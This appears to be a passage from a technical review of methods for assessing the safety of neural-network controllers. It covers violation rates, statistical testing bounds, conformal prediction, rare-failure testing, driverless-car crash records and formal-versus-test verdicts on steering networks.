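Controllers make many decisions, so the chance of at least one unsafe decision grows even when the violation rate is low. If one decision in 10,000 is unsafe and decisions are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe decision in 1,000 is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. A robot that decides ten times a second makes 1,000 decisions in 100 seconds. After 10,000 decisions, the chance is 63%.

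A controller's decisions are rarely independent, because each sensor reading usually resembles the last. If 0.01% of decisions are unsafe, the chance that a mission of 1,000 decisions contains at least one unsafe decision could be anywhere from 0.01% to 10%. It is 10% if no mission contains more than one unsafe decision, and 0.01% if every decision is unsafe in a few missions and none is unsafe in the rest.

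Controllers with the same violation rate per decision can have very different accident rates, depending on how the unsafe decisions are grouped. If they come in runs of 100, only about 0.1% of missions contain any, but each of those missions can include up to ten seconds of bad steering. That could easily cause a crash, whereas a single bad decision may do no harm.

### What happens after a violation

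A robot moving at 0.2 metres per second that turns towards a wall for a tenth of a second gets at most 2 centimetres closer. If it turns away at the next step, nobody is harmed, but the input still counts towards the violation rate.

Julian and Kochenderfer (*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2019) trained networks to reproduce a lookup table that tells a pilot when to climb or descend. The networks gave the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time. The system issues an advisory every second, so if each one had an independent 5.1% chance of differing from the table, about 88% of 40-second encounters would include at least one that did. Yet they used reachability analysis to prove that the two aircraft can never be within both 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other, assuming that the other aircraft flies level and the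 pilot's acceleration stays within set limits.

A violation rate for single decisions could also miss accidents that happen when every decision looks reasonable. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed for pilots who respond up to three seconds late, the proof failed. If the other aircraft is slightly above, the network advises the pilot to descend. But a pilot who is still following an earlier advisory to climb may pass through the other aircraft's altitude, and the network may then switch to "climb". Repeated reversals can keep the two aircraft close together. Limiting the system to one reversal made the encounters safe again.

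*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) proves an upper limit on the collision probability for a version of the same system. Much as Bacci and Parker did for random policies, it divides the possible encounters into cells and assumes the worst advisory that the networks could give in each. In the model, both aircraft accelerate at random, and after most advisories the pilot moves the wrong way 20% of the time. From the worst starting point 40 seconds ahead, the probability of a near-collision is at most 6.05%. The calculation took about ten days. This limit applies to a single encounter, so calculating an accident rate per flight hour would also require knowing how often encounters occur and how they begin.

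Some violations are also worse than others. Pore and colleagues trained their surgical robot to stay within a safe workspace defined by 11 limits. It violated only two of them, at rates of 24.4% on the side facing the spinal column and 9.4% on another, so its average across all 11 was 3.07%. A different version of the controller never broke the limit near the spine, but it broke one other limit on every input and averaged 14.52%. If hitting the spine is by far the worst outcome, the version with the higher average could be safer. Pore and colleagues suggest weighting the limits based on knowledge of the surgery.

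### ProVe's collision figures

The ProVe paper provides the best direct evidence that violation rates are useful. Corsi and colleagues trained many networks for a simplified version of ACAS Xu and chose six that achieved the maximum reward but had very different violation rates. They measured these rates on two rules: never turn left when another aircraft is close on the left, and never turn right when one is close on the right. They also included a network that met all 15 standard properties they used.

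| Violation rate on the two rules | Estimated collisions | Collisions divided by violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 50% | 14.21% | 0.28 |
| About 40% | 9.34% | 0.23 |
| About 30% | 8.22% | 0.27 |
| About 20% | 5.04% | 0.25 |
| About 10% | 3.71% | 0.37 |
| About 5% | 0.72% | 0.14 |
| Not given (meets all 15 properties) | 0.56% | – |

The six networks rank in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance only once in 720 times. The correlation is about 0.98. An engineer could not tell these networks apart by reward, so the violation rate would be a much better basis for choosing between them.

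Corsi and colleagues took a set of dangerous situations from Julian and Kochenderfer's data and compared each network's action with the correct one. They did not fly the aircraft, even in simulation, so their "collision" figure seems to be the share of wrong actions. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, note that a wrong advisory can send an aircraft towards the intruder, but it might also be a weak left turn when the correct advisory was a strong one. Julian and Kochenderfer proved that near-collisions were impossible with their vertical networks under their assumptions, but counting every wrong advisory as a collision would give those networks a collision rate of 5.1%.

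The correlation is also partly due to overlap between the two measures. A network that turns towards a nearby aircraft breaks one of the two rules, and its action will usually also differ from the correct one. Simulated encounters would have been a more independent test.

With only one network at each level, the results support ranking controllers whose violation rates differ widely, such as 5% and 50%, but don't show that a controller with a rate of 10% is reliably safer than one with 12%. They also give no way to convert a violation rate into a risk, since the ratio in the last column varies from 0.14 to 0.37 even on a single task. The last row shows that a network can meet all 15 properties and still choose wrong actions, because the list is incomplete.

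### Weighting inputs by how often they occur

If engineers know how often each situation occurs, they can replace volume with frequency. Suppose a delivery robot meets three kinds of situation:

| Situation | Share of volume | Unsafe share within it | Time in a warehouse | Time in a hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 90% | 0% | 95% | 60% |
| Corridor | 9% | 1% | 4.9% | 30% |
| Doorway | 1% | 50% | 0.1% | 10% |

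Weighting each row's unsafe share by its share of volume and adding up the results gives a violation rate of 0.59%. Weighting by share of time instead gives about 0.1% in the warehouse and 5.3% in the hospital for the same controller.

This is the idea behind an operational profile, the software engineer's term for an operating distribution. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, apply it to networks that classify data:

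1. Divide the inputs into cells small enough that one answer should be correct throughout each cell.
2. Sample each cell to estimate how often the network gets it wrong.
3. Use recorded data to estimate how often an input falls in each cell.
4. Multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the results.

For points on a square divided into 62,500 cells, weighting raised the estimated error rate from 0.30% to 0.49%, because the errors were concentrated where data was common. For handwritten digits, it lowered the estimate from 10.7% to 3.7%.

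The 0.49% estimate may be too low. The network got 1.8% of its test points wrong, and the method assumes that the data represents normal use. When a cell contains no labelled data, the method treats the network's most common answer there as correct, so it cannot detect when the network gets such a cell entirely wrong. The stated upper limit, also about 0.49%, should be the estimate plus 1.96 standard deviations, but the published numbers match the estimate plus 1.96 times the listed variance. If that variance is correct, the limit should be about 0.9%.

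A formal safety property avoids the labelling problem for a learned controller because it defines which actions are wrong for every input. But unlike a classifier, a controller influences which inputs it will see next. For example, a robot that drives closer to walls will get more readings from close to walls. Data recorded with an old controller may therefore weight inputs wrongly for a new one.

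Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2022) avoid this in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* by weighting only the starting states. For an underwater robot that learned to dock in a cage, they ran a reachability analysis from each of 500 starting states and weighted the results by how often each start occurs. The analysis follows whole trajectories, so it does not count a mistake that the robot corrects in time. However, it counts a safe start as unsafe when its bounds are too loose, so the estimated reliability was lower than in ordinary simulation. With an earlier version of the reachability tool, almost every start appeared unsafe.

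Dong and colleagues estimated the frequencies by starting the robot at random points in a water tank. The estimated distribution stabilized as they added more starts, which suggests that they had enough data from the tank but does not show that a robot at sea would start from the same positions equally often. They also acknowledge that their method requires a complete model of the robot and its surroundings and is hard to scale up.

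Classifiers are also hard to check at scale, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking only the most common cells, for example those that cover 99% of use, and assuming that the network always fails in the rest. This is cautious, but it means the estimated failure rate cannot be below 1%, which is far too high for most safety-critical machines.

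The frequency of rare situations is also the hardest to estimate. If n independent records contain no unsafe inputs, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that such inputs make up less than about 3/n of the total. Showing that a machine meets an unsafe input less than once in 10,000 decisions therefore takes about 30,000 records, even if we know exactly which inputs are unsafe. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) warns that deployment records may contain few examples of important kinds of task, and the same could easily be true of a robot's logs.

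### Shift and adversaries

A weighted estimate applies only while the machine's use stays the same. Suppose the estimate is 0.1%, and then 2% of the machine's time moves to situations that the old data did not include. If the controller fails in all of them, the true rate is about 2.1%. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) likewise notes that a landing controller that is reliable under validation conditions may be much less reliable under others. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) limits its results to the period between significant software updates or changes in driving conditions, unless the model is extended to account for such changes. Engineers can monitor incoming data for sudden changes, but the machine may already be in danger by the time they notice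 one.

The weights stop mattering if an attacker can choose the inputs. An attacker who can set the toy controller's inputs to (1, 0) will make it fail every time, even if that input never occurs in normal use. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, also from 2021, Zhao, Huang and colleagues propose testing mainly for failures that are likely to occur in use, since fixing very rare ones does little to improve reliability. This makes sense when inputs arise by chance, but an attacker could look for the failures that such testing skips.

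The same problem affects the collision limit of 6.05%, which assumes that the other aircraft chooses between three accelerations at random, as a hostile pilot would not. Julian and Kochenderfer note that their method cannot guarantee safety against an aircraft at least as manoeuvrable as the controlled one, because it could chase the controlled aircraft into a near-collision.

Some systems can avoid having to weight mistakes by how often they occur, by correcting every known mistake. Christensen and colleagues compare a collision-avoidance network with the original lookup table at every point in the table and store the correct advisory wherever the network is wrong. Their best network designs matched at least 97% of the table, so the list of corrections was small enough for aircraft hardware. The combined system gives the right advisory at every point in the table, however often each one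 occurs. This works only because the table has a finite number of points and a correct answer for each, which a robot with 21 continuous inputs does not have.

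## Statistical evaluation by running the controller

Engineers can avoid most of the problems with violation rates by running the controller in realistic conditions and counting how often it fails. Each situation then comes up about as often as it would in use, a mistake that the machine corrects in time doesn't count, and engineers don't have to know in advance which inputs are unsafe. The method works for a controller of any size, but measuring rare failures takes an enormous number of runs.

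### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a controller fails on each run with probability p, independently of every other run. It then completes n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time, so we solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and get

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so this is close to 3/n when n is large. The limit is 2.95% after 100 clean runs, 0.30% after 1,000 and 0.03% after 10,000. It is Wilks's bound applied to whole runs instead of inputs. The robot policies that Corsi and colleagues selected each completed 100 trials without a collision, which therefore shows only that each collides in fewer than about 3% of trials.

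When some runs fail, statisticians use the exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934. For k failures in n runs, the upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summed from i = 0 to k.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i runs fail. The lower limit solves the same equation with the sum running from k to n. Two failures in 1,000 runs give an interval from 0.02% to 0.72%. An engineer who needs only an upper limit can put 0.05 on the right-hand side of the first equation, which gives these values:

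| Failures seen | 95% upper limit, for large n | Runs needed to show a failure rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 2,995 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 6,290 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | about 10,500 |

The team has to choose a row before the test starts. If it plans for 2,995 clean runs, sees a failure and extends the test to 4,740 runs, a bad controller gets two chances to pass, and the risk of passing it rises above 5%.

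The formulas also assume that runs are independent, and this assumption is easy to violate. Suppose a team tests a robot 1,000 times, but in only ten buildings, and whether it crashes depends entirely on the building. The 1,000 runs then count as only ten independent tests, and the upper limit is 26% rather than 0.3%.

The controller must stay the same throughout testing, and the team must not have used the test runs to choose it. If 20 candidates each fail on 1% of runs and each gets 299 test runs, there is a 64% chance that at least one has no failures. A team that picks that one and reports an upper limit of 1% on its failure rate has learned very little about it. Testing the chosen controller on fresh runs would solve the problem.

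### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking applies this kind of counting to a formally stated property and a formal model of the task. *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) extended it to learned policies. The method starts with a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes. At each step of a simulation, the tool passes the current state to the network and carries out the action it returns. Because the network chooses every action, only the outcomes are left to chance, so the tool can simulate many runs and count how many satisfy the property.

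They stop when the estimate q′ is close enough to the true probability q. In their experiments, the chance of an error larger than 0.01 had to be below 5%. The usual approximation for the number of runs is

n ≈ 1.96² q(1 − q)/0.01²,

which is about 9,600 when q is 50%, 3,460 when it is 10% and 380 when it is 1%. A policy that nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails therefore needs the fewest runs. Gros and colleagues saw this in practice: barely trained and well-trained policies were quick to analyse, and those in between took longest. A bound that holds for every q, the same one that RNN-ProVe uses, requires about 18,400 runs.

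An error of 0.01 is far too coarse for most safety claims, because with an error that large, one cannot distinguish a policy that crashes once in 10,000 runs from one that crashes once in 200. Measuring a crash probability of one in a million to within 10% of its value would take about 380 million runs.

If the question is only whether the failure rate is acceptable, a sequential test can require far fewer runs. The tester chooses an acceptable rate and an unacceptable one, say 0.1% and 1%, and tracks how many times more likely the results are under the second than under the first. Each failure multiplies this ratio by 10, and each success multiplies it by 0.991. With a 5% risk of error in either direction, the test accepts the controller after 326 runs without a failure. One failure adds about 255 runs, and the test rejects the controller if two failures occur in the first 180 runs. The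 tool that Gros and colleagues used includes a test of this kind.

They tested their method on Racetrack, in which a car on a grid has to reach a finish line without hitting a wall. The road is slippery, so each attempt to change speed or direction fails 20% of the time. They estimated the crash probability from every cell of the map, with the car starting at rest, and drew the results as a heat map. On the smallest track, the best network crashed less than 10% of the time from most cells. On the two larger tracks, it crashed more than half the time from large areas of the map.

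The maps also revealed faults that the training scores did not show. On one track, average reward rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 rounds of training, but the chance of reaching the finish from an area near the start fell below 25%. On a ring-shaped track, a network that always started training from the starting line learned to drive the bottom route but not the top one. An average over all starts would have made both faults harder to see. However, each cell's estimate has its own 5% chance of being off by more than 0.01, so a map with several hundred cells may contain a few dozen such errors.

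The method works well on large models because it never stores all the states. Gros and colleagues scaled one track up to almost 150 million states, and the number of runs needed per cell hardly changed. But every run takes place inside the model, and *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) lists a formal, executable model as the method's main requirement. The network in Gros and colleagues' experiments also received the car's exact position and speed rather than a camera image.

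### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a set of test runs to make a statement about the next run. It requires scoring each run by how badly it went. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) scored each run of a simulated car by adding the total distance it strayed outside a series of safe boxes to its final distance from the target. A score of zero means the car stayed safe and reached the target.

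The procedure takes n test runs and a permitted error δ:

1. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
2. Compute l = (1 − δ)(n + 1), rounded up to a whole number.
3. Let q be the l-th lowest score.

The next run then scores at most q with probability at least 1 − δ. If the runs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of seeing them, the new run is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when all the runs are ranked by score. It therefore lands in one of the first l places with probability l/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − δ. This holds for any distribution of scores, and the runs do not have to be independent.

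Xu and colleagues ran each of three controllers 1,000 times, and every run scored zero. With δ = 0.001, l is 1,000, so q is the highest score, zero. They conclude that any future run is "certified" to be safe with 99.9% confidence.

The basic bound gives a weaker result for the same 1,000 clean runs, namely 95% confidence that the controller fails at most 0.3% of the time. Both calculations are correct, but the 99.9% is an average over all the sets of 1,000 runs that Xu and colleagues might have drawn. Some sets contain an unusually bad run, so q is high enough to cover nearly every future run. Others contain only good runs, so q is too low. If no two runs have the same score, the share of future runs that q covers is below 99.9% for 37% of sets and below 99.7% for 5% of them. Someone deploying a controller after drawing one set cannot tell whether that set made q too low.

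The stronger claim, that a particular controller fails at most 0.1% of the time, would have required Xu and colleagues to complete 2,995 runs without a failure instead of 1,000, at 95% confidence. Each simulation took about 0.025 seconds, so all 2,995 would have taken about 75 seconds.

The procedure is a statistical evaluation, although they call it formal verification, and its guarantee covers only runs that arise in the same way as the tests. They drew the starting points uniformly from a set and the disturbances uniformly from a box three times as wide as the one they designed the controller for. The wider box was a cautious choice, but the guarantee would still not cover a road where the wind always blows from the left. When they enlarged the set of starting points by 10%, 20% and 30%, they ran 1,000 new tests for each enlargement, as the method requires.

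### Two layers of probability

The basic bound contains two probabilities, one for how often the controller fails and one for how often the test misleads us. Conformal prediction merges them into one number. Many recent guarantees keep them apart, including those in Lavaei (2025), in *Data-Driven Stochastic Control*, which have the form

P( P(the system stays safe) ≥ 1 − β₁ ) ≥ 1 − β₂.

The inner probability concerns the random disturbances that the machine will meet, and the outer one concerns the data. For a simulated spacecraft, Lavaei obtained β₁ = 0.07 and β₂ = 0.04. With confidence 0.96, in other words, the spacecraft stays safe for 20 steps with probability at least 0.93. (His controllers come from an optimisation over recorded data and are not neural networks, but guarantees for learned controllers can take the same form.)

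The 0.93 comes from a certificate like the ones for random motion, except that the function's average may rise by up to ψ per step. If the function is at most η at every starting state and at least δ at every unsafe one, then in the simplest version the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is at most (η + ψT)/δ. For example, with η = 1, ψ = 0.05 and δ = 40, that probability is at most 5% over 20 steps. Allowing a larger ψ makes a certificate easier to find, but the bound on the probability then rises faster with every step.

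The 0.96 comes from the data. Lavaei repeated one experiment 1,283 times with the same starting state and commands, so the runs differed only because of the noise. At each step, the chance that the average squared noise in these runs was more than 0.01 from its true value is at most about 0.5%. Over the experiment's eight steps, the total risk is at most about 4%, which gives the 0.96. If the average was off by more than 0.01 at any step, the certificate may be wrong and the 0.93 has no support.

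More data would reduce β₂ towards zero but would not change β₁, because the spacecraft would still meet random disturbances. To reduce β₁, an engineer needs a better controller, a better certificate or tighter limits on the noise. If we only want the chance that the next mission fails, averaged over the possible data sets, we can add the two risks and get at most 11%. But we can't tell from the sum alone whether to collect more data or redesign the controller.

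Lavaei's method assumes that polynomials describe the spacecraft's motion, that sensors measure every state variable, and that the engineer knows upper limits on the average size and spread of the noise. A worst-case analysis of the same spacecraft, with disturbances of up to 0.15 in each direction, found no safe controller, so the only guarantee available here was a probabilistic one.

Data can sometimes prove a property for every case, if we also know how quickly the result can change between points. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, a survey by Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), treats these guarantees as a separate class from statistical ones. For example, the output of the toy controller with c = 1.5 changes by at most √2 for each unit of distance between two inputs. When we test it once at the centre of each quarter of the square, the output is at least 1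 every time. No point is more than 0.354 from the nearest centre, so the output can be at most 0.5 lower anywhere else. The four samples therefore prove that it never falls below 0.5. For whole runs of a machine, the limit on how quickly outcomes change is usually much larger and much harder to establish, because small differences at the start can grow with every step.

### Looking for rare failures

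Importance sampling makes failures more common in the test and then corrects for this. The tester draws situations from a distribution g that favours dangerous ones, instead of from the operating distribution f, and counts a failure in situation x as f(x)/g(x) failures. The total count divided by the number of runs estimates the failure probability in operation.

If a drone crashes whenever an upward gust exceeds four standard deviations, and gusts follow a bell curve centred on zero, the probability of a crash is about 0.0032%, so 100,000 ordinary runs would produce about three crashes. If we centre the test gusts on four standard deviations instead, half the runs end in a crash, and we give each crash a very small weight to correct for the shift. A thousand of these runs are enough to estimate the crash probability to within about 7%. The same precision would take about seven million ordinary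 runs.

But suppose the drone also crashes in equally strong downward gusts, so the true crash probability is twice as high. Our test gusts are centred on strong upward ones and will almost never include a strong downward one, so we would still estimate 0.0032% with the same small margin of error. Importance sampling is reliable only if g covers every important way to fail, and the tester often doesn't know what those are.

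Adaptive stress testing looks for failures without estimating how common they are. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015). A search algorithm chooses the disturbances at each step of a simulation, such as the wind or the other aircraft's manoeuvres. Its score rises when it causes a failure and falls when it uses unlikely disturbances, so it looks for the most probable path to an accident. For example, one gust of four standard deviations is about 33 times less likely than four gusts in a row of 1.5 standard deviations each. If both would bring the drone down, an engineer should worry about the second path first. Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu, and found sequences of events that led to near mid-air collisions.

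A failure that such a search finds is real, at least in the simulator, and shows the engineer what to fix. If a million runs of the search find no failure, the limit of 3/1,000,000 does not apply, because the runs are neither independent nor typical of use. Many of them may be near-copies of each other. The search also needs some sign that it is getting closer to a failure, such as two aircraft passing at a shorter distance, so it can easily miss a fault that gives no warning until it happens.

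### Failure rates too low to test

For airliners, regulators expect catastrophic failures of a system to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. If failures happen at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of no failure in T hours is e^(−λT), so the 95% upper confidence limit on λ after T hours without a failure is about 3/T. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour therefore takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, which a thousand aircraft flying continuously would need about 342 years to accumulate.

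Butler and Finelli set out this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and examined two apparent ways around it. The first is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate, but they found that this also requires far more testing than anyone can do when the target is so low. The second is to run several independently written programs and combine their outputs by voting. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if just 1% of one program's failures coincide with the other's, both fail together once in 10 million hours. Independence would have to hold almost perfectly, and checking that it does takes as much testing as checking the whole system. Knight and Leveson had already tested 27 versions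 of a program written by different programmers in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), and found that they failed together much more often than chance would explain. Two neural networks trained in the same simulator probably share even more of their faults.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If we know only that a system has run for t hours without failure, and we treat every failure rate as equally plausible beforehand, the chance that it runs for another s hours without failure is t/(t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000. A failure-free record is therefore good evidence only about a period much shorter than the record. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other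 evidence, such as the quality of the development process, experience with earlier products and formal proofs, and judged that none of it could make up such a large shortfall.

The numbers for cars are smaller but still large. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) starts from the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet must drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million, miles without a death. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

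### What prior evidence can add

These calculations assume no prior knowledge of the system, but engineers usually know something about it before they test it. Bayesian inference combines that knowledge with the test results, but the answer can depend heavily on how the engineers express what they knew. Conservative Bayesian inference, developed in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), reduces this problem. The engineer specifies only a small part of a prior belief, and the method fills in the rest as pessimistically as possible.

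Suppose that engineers are 90% sure, before any road test, that a car has at most a tenth of the human death rate. They say nothing about the other 10%. In the worst case, the car has exactly a tenth of the human rate with probability 0.9, and is very slightly worse than a human with probability 0.1, which makes the bad version as hard as possible to detect. After t miles without a death, the probability that the car is at least as safe as a human is then at least

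0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1·e^(−(λ − ε)t)),

where λ is the human death rate per mile and ε is a tenth of it. This reaches 95% after 76 million miles, compared with RAND's 275 million. (This 95% is the probability that the car is safe enough, given the prior belief, whereas RAND's is a confidence level.)

The reduction in test miles depends on strong prior evidence. If the engineers are 50% sure, they need 300 million miles, slightly more than RAND's figure. If they are 95% sure, they need no test at all, which is a good reason to check the basis for the 95%. The target for airliners remains impractical to test, because showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about 830 million hours with the same 90% belief.

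### The record of driverless cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has the most useful record for judging what testing at this scale can establish. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and it compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The crash counts come from reports that federal regulators require. The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault, and they reflect the whole service, including remote staff who can advise the cars, rather than one learned controller.

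The cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The published rates imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers, and three serious crashes, compared with 58. Because there were only three serious crashes, the 95% interval for that reduction is wide, but even its lower end is 85%, and its upper end is 99%.

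| Type of crash with injuries | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles moving sideways | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
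| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

All these differences are statistically significant. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) had already found similar ones in a peer-reviewed analysis of the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo reports that injury crashes in that analysis fell by 92% for pedestrians, 82% for cyclists and 96% at intersections. Among crashes that set off an airbag, the difference is not significant for two types. Waymo had nine head-on crashes against an expected 13, and 19 crashes that followed an earlier collision against an expected 30.

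Waymo raises the human injury rate in its comparison because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment the reduction would still be about 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Waymo also weights the human rates by where in each city its cars drive, but it can't match them for time of day. Quartz (2026) overstated how close the match is when it described the human drivers as travelling "identical routes". None of the cities gets much snow, and the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so the results are weak evidence of how they would do in snow or on a country road.

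Waymo has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it does not report them separately. Its total is just short of RAND's 275 million miles, which would be enough only if there were no deaths. A single fatal crash, even one in which a speeding driver hits a stationary Waymo, would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The comparison should also be with deaths on the streets where Waymo operates, not with the national average. The evidence on deaths is so far indirect. The category of serious crashes includes fatal ones, and Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

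The 271.3 million miles also combine many versions of the software, which breaks the assumption of a fixed controller. Waymo acknowledges this and explains that splitting the data by version would leave too little for each one. The total was 220.6 million miles at the end of March, so about 19% of the driving took place in the following three months, which weights the data towards recent versions.

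If Waymo did not revise its earlier figures, the cars had about 27 injury crashes in those three months, or 0.53 per million miles, compared with 0.71 before. This is little evidence of better software, because the expected rate for human drivers fell by almost the same proportion, from 3.9 to about 3.2 per million miles, probably because the cars did more of their driving in safer areas. The cars' crash rate was 83% below the expected human rate, compared with 82% before, and with only 27 crashes that difference is too small to be meaningful.

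Pooling data across versions can also hide a bad update. Suppose a new version tripled the rate of injury crashes and drove 20 million miles before anyone noticed. It would cause about 27 extra crashes, but the overall reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82% to 80%. Engineers would have to evaluate the new version separately, and the mileage they needed would depend on the type of crash. They could show that it has no more injury crashes than human drivers after less than a million miles without one. For serious crashes, they would need about 14 million miles without one. For deaths, the count of miles would start again from zero with every update.

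Changing the location or the vehicle raises the same problem. In September 2026 Waymo announced an estimate that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries, based on the difference between expected and actual crash numbers in five metropolitan areas. In July it had announced that it was preparing to drive without a human in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and had begun testing a new vehicle with a specialist on board.

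## Formal verdicts and test verdicts on the same controllers

Several research groups have both tested a controller and tried to prove it safe. The two verdicts often differ, and both can be right. A controller can pass its tests and fail the proof because the proof covers situations that no test included, relies on bounds that are too loose, or uses a different model of the machine. An engineer can learn little from a disagreement until someone works out which of these caused it.

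### Four steering networks on two roads

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) give the most detailed comparison in *Testing Between the Test Cases*. They trained four networks to steer a simulated car using images from a front camera. The car travels at a constant 20 miles per hour, and the network sets the steering five times a second. Two networks drive on a highway and two on an arterial road, which is a 1.42-mile lap with tighter corners. On each road, one network learned only from clear conditions ("clear-trained") and the other from clear conditions, fog, night and low sun ("mixed-trained"). The networks range in size from 5,152 to 101,888 ReLUs.

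Each network drove three laps in each condition. A lap fails if any part of the car leaves the lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car is 2.164 metres wide, so the car can drift at most 0.668 metres (2.19 feet) from the centre of the lane.

A proof needs a set of images that covers every strength of fog, not just the fog in the test. Ghalan and colleagues rendered the same view twice from each of a series of positions along the road, once clear and once in fog, and blended the two pixel by pixel:

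image(s) = clear + s × (fog − clear), for s between 0 and 1.

The verifier then has to handle one unknown number instead of thousands of pixels. At each position, CROWN bounds how far the steering can move from its clear-weather value as s varies, with the range of s split into 16 pieces to keep the bounds tight. The arterial lap has 133 positions, 1.6 seconds apart. Ghalan and colleagues average the change in steering over all of them, because a twitch to the left followed by one to the right hardly moves the car. They certify a network if this average stays within a tolerance even when s takes a different value at every position.

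They describe the 10¹³³ combinations of ten strengths at each of 133 positions as "impossible to drive and impossible to sample", but finding the worst one takes only 1,330 runs of the network. The average has a separate term for each position, so the worst combination takes the worst strength at each. The proof also covers the strengths between those ten.

### How much steering error is too much

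The tolerance comes from the width of the lane. A constant steering error turns the car steadily, so the sideways drift grows with the square of time. For a car with speed v and distance L between its axles, a steering error of Δ radians that lasts T seconds causes a drift of

y = v²T²Δ/(2L).

With y = 0.668 m, v = 8.94 m/s, L = 3.005 m and T = 1.85 s, Δ is 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees. This is 1.2% of the 70 degrees that the network's steering output can command.

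Three of these four numbers are measurements or settings. The fourth, T, stands for how long an error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues fitted T on the highway, using the average steering error at which the car began to leave its lane, and kept the same value for the arterial road.

### The verdicts

The table gives the largest drift from the lane centre for the laps that passed.

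| Network | Condition | Highway laps | Highway proof | Arterial laps | Arterial proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-trained | Clear | Passed, 0.91 ft | Trivial | Passed, 1.37 ft | Trivial |
| | Fog | Passed, 1.32 ft | Certified | Left the lane | Not certified |
| | Night | Left the lane | Not certified | Left the lane | Not certified |
| | Low sun | Left the lane | Not certified | Left the lane | Not certified |
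| Mixed-trained | Clear | Passed, 0.39 ft | Trivial | Passed, 1.30 ft | Trivial |
| | Fog | Passed, 0.37 ft | Certified | Passed, 1.95 ft | Not certified |
| | Night | Passed, 0.85 ft | Certified | Passed, 1.00 ft | Not certified |
| | Low sun | Passed, 0.54 ft | Certified | Passed, 2.19 ft | Certified |

The proofs for clear conditions are trivial because the method measures changes from the clear image. Of the other 12 cases, the formal and test verdicts agree on all six from the highway and four of the six from the arterial road.

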